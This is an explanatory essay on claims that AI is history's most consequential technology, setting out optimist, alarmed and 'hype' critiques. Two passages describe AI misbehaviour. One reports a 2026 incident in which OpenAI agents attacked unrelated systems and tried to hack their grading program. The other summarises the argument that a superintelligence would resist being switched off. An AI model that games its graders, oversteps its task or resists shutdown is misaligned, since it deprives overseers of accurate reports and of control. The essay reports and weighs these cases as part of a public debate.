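# Is AI the most consequential technology in history? Hype, alarm and criticism in the public debate

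## What is claimed, and how the claim became public

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that develops machines to do tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, reading a scan or writing a program. For most of its history, it mainly interested specialists and readers of science fiction. Interest spread after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. Heads of AI companies, many researchers and some campaigners now say that AI may change the world more than any technology before it. Some mean this as a promise, some as a warning, and some as both. Part of the public considers it hype, meaning public claims that overstate what a technology can do, or how soon, and so attract attention and money.

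### Scale, speed and danger

People who call AI the most consequential technology in history may be making a claim about how much it will change the world, how soon it will do so, or how likely it is to cause disaster. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

The best-known statement about the scale of AI's impact comes from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. The World Economic Forum reported in *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) that he called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" at Davos in January 2018. He gave no timeline and was optimistic about the outcome.

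*Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that many sceptics underrate AI's potential for "transformative impact within years rather than decades". It does not promise that the impact will be good. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* go further and assign years to particular events.

The shortest version of the claim that AI is dangerous is a sentence that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the sentence, which states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the plainest case of an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Because the sentence gives no probability or date, someone who saw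 a one in a hundred chance of extinction half a century away and someone who expected it within five years could both sign in good faith.

Past technologies show that one of these claims can be true without the others. Electric motors changed manufacturing enormously, but slowly. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) explains that steam-powered factories had one engine turning long drive shafts, and managers needed time to see that they could place small motors wherever the production line needed them. Nuclear weapons went from laboratory to use within a few years and put whole cities at risk, but they didn't change most people's daily work. AI might resemble electric motors, nuclear weapons or neither.

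### What "consequential" could mean

"Consequential" has no unit of measurement, so the ranking of technologies depends on the measure chosen. Among earlier technologies, the engines and machines of the industrial revolution are the strongest candidates if the measure is income per person. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics are the strongest if it is life expectancy, and fire and the steam engine if it is energy use. Writing, gunpowder and nuclear weapons rank higher if it is political order, meaning who can govern, tax or threaten whom, although nuclear weapons would hardly figure in a ranking by income. Nobody can check a comparison of AI with fire unless the speaker names a measure. The word also covers both good and harmful effects, so a technology that ended civilisation would be at least as consequential as one that ended disease.

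Transformative AI is a narrower term for AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This standard is high but lower than the slogan's, since AI could match the industrial revolution and still be less consequential than farming. The definition concerns only effects, so many unremarkable systems used in every office and factory could together meet it.

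Superintelligence, by contrast, is defined by ability. It means AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A superintelligent machine would have no transformative effect if its makers kept it switched off. Anyone who argues that superintelligence would be transformative therefore has to explain how its abilities would produce such effects, and how fast.

### From the "last invention" to the extinction statement

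The claim in its modern form is about sixty years old. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

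Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he left that condition out when he restated the claim in his conclusions. The argument also depends on each machine finding improvements large enough to make the next round possible. Good did not show that this would happen, and wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

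Good's essay discusses the scale of the machine's effects, how soon it might arrive and its dangers. An earlier estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good suggested a value of one "megakeynes" for the machine, a million times as much, but remarked that "the sign is uncertain". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He wrote that the human race might become redundant, but in his opening sentence he said that human survival depended on building the machine early.

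The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good had also guessed that the machine would rest on a very large artificial neural network, learn through positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease, and those guesses look right today, though the tiny radio transmitters he expected to connect the neurons proved unnecessary. Their accuracy does not show that he was right about the intelligence explosion. According to a biography of him on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so a weak source, he later suspected that the word "survival" in his first sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

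For decades, only a small circle of people discussed the idea. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* from Good to the writers Vernor Vinge (1993) and Ray Kurzweil (2005), who called it the "technological singularity". Their organisation, the Singularity Institute, existed to reduce the risk that a singularity would be catastrophic. Later, a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a research centre at Cambridge to study "extinction-level" risks. The announcement, CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, took its title from Good's phrase.

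Pichai had a far larger audience. Around the time of his Davos appearance, he told a televised town hall in San Francisco that AI was "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire". Gizmodo (2018) mocked the remark, pointing out that the servers that run AI need electricity and that AI was central to Google's business. Less of the coverage focused on what he said next, that fire "kills people, too" and that people had had to overcome its downsides. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'* (Prakash, 2023) recalls those remarks and reports an April 2023 interview in which he repeated the comparison, adding "anything that we've done in the past". Google was then rushing to release a chatbot, Bard, to compete with ChatGPT. Some people take Pichai for a salesman, and he did have products to promote in both years. Others think he believes what he says, and his wording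 hardly changed even though the products did.

The warnings reached front pages in the same spring. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The online count of signatures stands at 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement by Mila, the institute he founded. The letter combined all the claims, saying that AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", and that the risks to society were profound. It ended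 by citing as a precedent that society had "hit pause on other technologies" that were potentially catastrophic.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three companies building the most advanced systems also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers had deliberately kept the statement short, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) found that its preamble was more than twice as long. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. An accompanying post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can hold publicly without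 seeming absurd. It also noted that no executive from Meta had signed.

Because the statement was short, people who disagreed about dates, odds and remedies could all sign it. Its brevity also left room for others to add their own interpretations. The signatories had endorsed a claim about priorities, but the Center for AI Safety's own headline made a claim about the size of the risk, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

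### How coverage changed

News coverage of AI had been growing, and some of it had been getting more pessimistic, long before 2023. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every article that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million. They extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's outlook on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any particular hope or fear it expressed.

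AI's share of the newspaper's coverage fell after 1987, when disappointed expectations brought on a slump known as an "AI winter", and reached its lowest point in 1995. It climbed steeply from late 2009 and by 2016 was more than four times the 2009 level, according to the researchers' HackerNoon summary, also titled *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and worry about jobs rose sharply. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

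The tripling needs some care because Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in three decades, and they counted a paragraph if a single worker had marked it. When they checked that rule on another fear, military use, about one in five marks was wrong. A similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 makes the trend more credible. The newspaper data come only from the *New York Times* and stop six years before ChatGPT, but they show that this fear was growing in print well before any company had a popular chatbot to sell.

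Scholars of the subject remember the coverage as more extreme than those counts suggest. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, who repeatedly described stories polarised between threat and cure-all. The academics blamed the media, science fiction and large technology companies, all of which profit from attention. The study collected impressions and did not count stories. The academics may have remembered threatening stories more easily than the more numerous hopeful ones.

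The fullest study of the years around ChatGPT's release is by Anthis and colleagues. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, using software that groups words by which other words appear near them. They also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. On Twitter, existential risk emerged as a separate topic, and the words nearest to it included "utopia" as well as "destroy" and "wipe out". The interviewees disagreed about how to build AI, whether it is a tool or something closer to a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. When they discussed the moral questions, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. One said he would "switch off completely" at words like "catastrophic".

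Anthis and colleagues take this to suggest that warnings about AI can spread without the policy arguments attached to them. A campaigner may argue that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly, but only the first claim spreads, and it excites investors. They cite Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is only one case, and the researchers did not measure the effects of warnings. They also recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn, in English.

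*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a set of language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, and had two human coders check the results for thirty speakers. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what today's systems can do. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The podcast's guests do not represent the public, but the finding suggests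 that much of the disagreement is less about values than about speed and danger, which can be informed by evidence.

There are four views on these questions. Some researchers and company heads think AI may well be the most consequential technology in history, because machines that do intellectual work could speed up all kinds of invention, including improvements to themselves. Critics call this hype. They say companies exaggerate what their products can do to raise money, and that alarmed opponents who believe the exaggerations help promote those claims, which Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and stay under human control. Others see the alarm itself as the danger, because panic could lead to bad laws and keep people from a useful technology.

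## The case that AI may be the most consequential technology in history

People who rank AI above every earlier technology usually rest their case on research. Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, while printing presses and telegraphs carried information. People still had to do the inventing, so its pace depended on how many of them worked on a problem and how good they were at it. An AI that could do research would loosen that limit. The argument has four steps:

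1. AI can do the work of researchers, or soon will.
2. Anyone with enough computers can run many copies of such a system, so the supply of researchers could grow far faster than any human population.
3. Research produces new technologies, and much more research would produce them sooner.
4. AI is one of those technologies. Better AI would do better research on AI, so the effects could compound.

The claim about scale depends mainly on step 3, because a machine that invented medicines, materials and weapons would be partly responsible for all their effects. The claim about speed depends on copying and compounding. The four steps do not imply disaster without the further premise that people might lose control of such systems or use them to do great harm.

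Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might then lose control of them, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

Compounding is the least certain step, and I. J. Good asserted it in 1965 without demonstrating it. Suppose that making AI 10% better leads to a further 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to about 20% and stop. If each 10% leads instead to a further 12%, progress accelerates until something such as a shortage of chips or electricity holds it back.

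There is some evidence that the process has begun. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has argued the case most fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group had found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. A single doubling fits either of the cases above, since it doesn't show whether the next one will take less time or more.

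### What the optimists expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) described "powerful AI" as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, but did not argue that it was certain to come soon. He assumed that it would come and asked what the following five to ten years would look like.

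Amodei's main prediction, reproduced in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. This roughly tenfold speed-up is smaller than millions of tireless geniuses might suggest, because he allows for the time cells take to grow and patients take to recover. In *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) highlights his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Critics who expect slow diffusion, the spread of a technology into workplaces and institutions, think he should allow for much more delay.

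If the prediction came true, AI would rival vaccines and antibiotics in its effect on life expectancy. Amodei gives personal reasons for caring about this, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But two of his own comparisons stop short of ranking AI first. He has called AI potentially the latest in "a long line of technological miracles", and Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, put it among the rare technologies that reshape all of policy, alongside nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution.

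Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, his laboratory's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Finding the shape used to take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold shows that AI can speed up biology. But it makes only one kind of prediction, and biologists still decide how to use the results, so it is weaker evidence that AI can take over the researcher's job.

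Both men temper their optimism about AI. Amodei wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow down, and Hassabis supported him, saying that the "direction is correct for meeting this critical moment" (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*).

### What the pessimists fear

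Some people worry about who, or what, will use these abilities. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to wield it. One of his examples, which appears in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), is a disturbed loner who today could carry out a school shooting but couldn't release a plague. With AI's help, that person would have the skills of a trained virologist. Amodei also fears that AI could overpower humanity or sustain a worldwide dictatorship. Fortune (2026) quoted his view that powerful AI may be the most serious threat to national security in a century. But he said he was not claiming that any of this was certain, or even likely.

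Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than designing its goals directly. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the AI will pursue once it is much more capable, so a superintelligence would probably want something its makers never intended. Whatever it wanted, it would have a use for the Earth's resources and a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

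Each step in that argument is disputable. Training might instil goals close enough to the intended ones. People might learn from the failures of weaker systems before a stronger one could do irreversible harm. Or progress might be gradual enough for defences to keep up. The book's title allows for none of these possibilities, and someone who gave each a fair chance would consider catastrophe a serious risk rather than a near certainty.

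Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, and that he has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. He often remarks that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Yoshua Bengio is most worried about systems that act in the world to achieve goals. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that would help scientists without pursuing aims of its own.

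The two camps agree about the scale of AI's effects and largely about how soon they will come. They disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, and therefore about what to do. Amodei considers the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling, and blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a political backlash. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes weekly about AI and whose views are much closer to Yudkowsky's, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei caricatures people more worried than he is. In Mowshowitz's view, Amodei concedes that AI might kill everyone and then asks people not to take that too seriously.

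Evidence that AI can pursue goals nobody gave it now comes from a real incident as well as thought experiments. Amodei's September essay describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. No one was hurt, and the damage was small. The incident supports the claim that training can produce unintended behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable swarm could defeat every defence.

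### The mathematics of 2026

Believers in the research argument can now cite results in mathematics that were out of reach a year earlier. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the results since May, when an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claude failed but made progress on a related question.

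In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine explains that the force's smoothness matters because mathematicians have sometimes used awkward forces to make fluids behave oddly, while the prize problem concerns well-behaved forces. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers a dispute over the proof's origins, in which OpenAI denies wrongdoing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside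 force.

Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the points where a certain function equals zero follow a strict pattern, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations of Lean specialists certified the proof within a day, using several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

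These results are strong evidence that AI can do the most difficult research, at least when working with an expert. Alpöge is an outstanding mathematician who had wanted to solve this problem since his student days. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that it had not been far ahead of him earlier. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries together that neither could make alone. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI, though it still needs work.

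It is also unclear how original the proof is. Many researchers had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a new theory. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says the proof seems to use "completely different ingredients" from an earlier OpenAI result on a weaker version of the hypothesis. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique. If existing technique turns out to be enough, that would count against the idea that AI invents new concepts, but it would hardly weaken the research argument, because plenty of useful research combines known ideas.

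*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI's ability does not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects it to extend further. In a comment that appears in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that could produce one.

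AI does seem likely to advance faster in fields where results can be tested quickly. The proof checker Lean shows almost at once whether a step is valid, so an AI system can try again thousands of times a day. AI research has similar measures of success, though they are noisier. A new drug, however, has to go through trials in people, and greater intelligence can't reveal in a week a side effect that takes five years to appear. The mathematical results are therefore stronger evidence that AI can help build better AI than that it will cure most diseases within a decade. They are also weak evidence of how much AI will change the world, since the Riemann hypothesis has few immediate uses outside mathematics.

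### Raising the alarm before the evidence is in

Some people think that if the chance of catastrophe is low, or nobody can estimate it well, that is a reason to keep quiet about it. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk, likened them to a magician's sleight of hand and suggested that they helped technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation.

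The philosopher Huw Price, a founder of the Cambridge centre that borrowed Good's phrase, answered it in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100.

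Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a crude standard for a danger to the whole species. With eight billion people alive, even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to an average of 800 deaths, and Hinton's lower figure of 10% is a million times that chance. Price does not endorse Hinton's or anyone else's estimate. He argues that those who want to set the subject aside must be extraordinarily sure that they are right, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure. He sees no need to choose between present and future harms, because good regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now limit what people can do later.

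Price considers two objections. The first is that the *Challenger* engineers had real evidence, whereas probabilities for AI are guesses. He replies that the difference is only of degree, since the engineers had no large trials either, and that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgement. The second, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities count, anybody can block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price accepts this as a fair worry in general, but says it doesn't apply here because leading scientists think the probability of disaster is far from tiny.

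That last reply relies on the judgement of experts who disagree with one another, and the alarmed experts' numbers will not persuade a sceptic who thinks they have reasoned badly. Price's rule also supports less than some campaigners need. It justifies investigating a risk and discussing it in public, but it does not justify calling the risk probable or settle which precautions are worth their drawbacks. Those limits matter to people who regard panic as a danger in itself.

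In his June 2026 essay, Amodei also argues for speaking early because a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A few years ago, anyone waiting for proof would have judged AI by what it could do then, when it resembled "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". But early warnings were also hard to act on, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He writes that Anthropic therefore asked first for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, and later for binding tests, once the risks were clearer.

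### Whether this generation should think itself special

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill has raised a more general objection. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* he argued that people should start with a very low probability that theirs is the most influential time there will ever be, because every generation could make that claim and at most one could be right. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species might, there will be 10,000 centuries, and the starting chance that any given one is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. Raising that to even odds would take evidence 10,000 times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in another. MacAskill doubted that arguments about AI were so reliable. He added that people's influence has tended to grow as they learn more, which suggests that later generations will have more influence.

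Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied that spreading the probability evenly is a mistake, because humanity can go extinct only once and people who live early face that danger first. An alternative is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives something that has not happened in *n* trials a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. Counting the 3,000 or so centuries since the human species appeared gives about 1 in 3,000 for this century. Counting only the 100 or so since the start of farming gives about 1 in 100. This estimate does not depend on the length of the future, but it depends heavily on where one starts counting.

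Other replies accept the low starting point and look for strong evidence. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated that if the world economy kept growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's pace must therefore be brief compared with any long history. MacAskill agrees that rapid growth makes the present unusual. However, this evidence applies to a few centuries as a group and does not single out the next decade or AI.

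MacAskill's objection concerns how much people alive now can influence the future, which is different from how much a technology changes the world. AI could transform the world while leaving this generation few real choices about it. The objection is strongest against the claim that the next few years will decide humanity's whole future, which depends on AI advancing quickly and being dangerous. It is much weaker against the claim about scale, which compares AI with earlier technologies. There are perhaps a few dozen serious candidates for the most consequential technology, so AI's starting odds are far better than 1 in 10,000.

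MacAskill himself has since taken up much of the research argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI that can do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

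## The case that the claim is hype

Amodei and Hassabis run companies that sell AI. Most people know to discount a seller's promises, but fewer think to discount the warnings of a seller or of campaigners who want to stop the seller. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave a reason to discount such warnings.

### Vinsel's argument

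In a Medium post, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel argued that many critics of technology accept the industry's description of its own products but call them harmful instead of beneficial. His example was social media. Facebook and Google make most of their money from advertising, so they tell advertisers that they can predict and influence what people do. In the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*, former employees of such companies warned that the platforms manipulate their users on a huge scale, and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* made a similar charge. Vinsel objected that these critics accepted the industry's claims about its persuasive power, although there was little independent evidence for them. The film might well have encouraged advertisers to buy more advertisements, because it presented the platforms as very effective at influencing people.

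Vinsel called this "criti-hype", or "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic borrows an inflated claim and passes it on to people who distrust companies but trust critics. He thought critics also had something to gain, since grants and attention go to those who study the technology of the moment. He returned to the complaint in 2024. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he wrote that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often go on to study "emerging" products that few people use and that can't yet have hurt many.

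Technology can be harmful even if Vinsel is right. A platform that cannot control minds, for example, can still leak private messages. The accusation of criti-hype holds only if the claim that critics have borrowed is inflated, and that has to be shown separately for each technology.

### How critics applied it to AI

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI is hype in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Bender and Hanna see AI as an elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents facts and citations, and talk of existential risk as a scam. Bender and other colleagues had earlier called such programs "stochastic parrots" because they piece together likely patterns of words without understanding them. If that is all AI is, people who warn that it could take over the world are advertising an ability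 it doesn't have.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it outranks every other. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. One of the institute's examples is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate on the grounds that people would not organise themselves to solve climate change and AGI had the best chance of solving it. The institute also argued that those most vocal about existential risk had done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry.

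Two essays made this argument in September 2026, after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had put human extinction back in the news. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic writing for the news site Zeteo, advised readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that people in the industry who warn of extinction are in effect calling their own work supremely important and asking for money on that scale.

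Seymour also attacked the idea, central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that training can give an AI goals its makers never intended. He argued that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may find it useful to describe its behaviour as goal-seeking, but in his view those who give such warnings mistake this description for a real cause that can produce new goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

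Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that even opponents of AI reinforce the companies' hype and power when they protest against "AI" as if it were a single agent, because the word doesn't refer to any one thing.

### How a claim could win money and influence

Sociologists have studied for decades how promises about the future affect what people do in the present, a field known as the sociology of expectations. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) notes that many scientific ventures depend on promises for their momentum, above all before anybody has shown that the product is useful. Scholars call such expectations "performative" because, as Nerlich (2017) explains, people who hear a certain future described start to act on it, for instance by investing, and so help to bring it about.

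Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this to AI. Ordinary hype gathers around a product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which almost nobody can check in the present. The paper lists nine uncertainties that sustain it. Four are about AGI itself: what the term means, what the technology would be for, when it would arrive and how it would earn money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. A narrowly defined product such as insulin leaves much less room for reinterpretation, because people can test whether it controls blood sugar.

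Together, the theory and the critics' essays describe a process that starts when a company claims extraordinary power for its technology. Hope and fear then both seem to confirm the claim, because a machine would have to be very powerful either to cure every disease or to kill everyone. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He finds this absurd, and it would be an absurd way to sell trucks, because a truck that catches fire is no better at pulling a load. A warning about AI can promote it, though, because an AI that could outwit every government could presumably also do a company's accounts.

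Belsunces Gonçalves also points to money and political access. Microsoft entered a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025 valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified about AI's dangers to the US Senate in May 2023. He also had a stake in a proposed remedy, since he co-founded Worldcoin, which is promoted as an identity and payment system for a world full of AI.

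Finally, the claim affects what gets built and how governments act. Investors who expect AGI fund enormous general-purpose models and projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan. Governments that expect it treat AI as an arms race. The AI Now Institute thinks warnings of catastrophe have contributed to increasingly aggressive controls on exports to China.

The process is plausible, but there is little evidence that warnings drive it. Belsunces Gonçalves relied on selected statements by prominent people and did not try to separate money attracted by fear from money attracted by ChatGPT's popularity. The paper also dates the Future of Life Institute's pause letter to six days after Altman's testimony, but the letter came out nearly two months before it.

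A deeper difficulty is that expectations attract money whether or not they are accurate. People had to believe in electric power before they would pay for power stations. Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, call hype a central force in how people imagine and enact the future. That may be right, but hype can push people towards a real technology as well as an imaginary one. *Hype as Governance*, a plainer account of the deep-hype argument, remarks that people often take a "tech guru" at face value on AGI, though nobody takes Harry Potter that way. The comparison assumes that AGI is fiction, but whether it is depends on what the machines can do, which the sociology of expectations can't determine.

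### Four charges that critics run together

People who call the claim hype may be making any of four charges:

- AI's capabilities are inflated.
- The people making the claim profit from it.
- Talk of the future obscures harms that AI does now.
- The debate shuts out experts from outside the industry.

The AI Now Institute makes all four charges in a single chapter. They are easy to confuse because they have the same targets, but only the charge about capabilities bears directly on whether the claim is true. A company can profit from saying something accurate, and newspapers can neglect nurses and warehouse workers while reporting correctly on what a new model can do.

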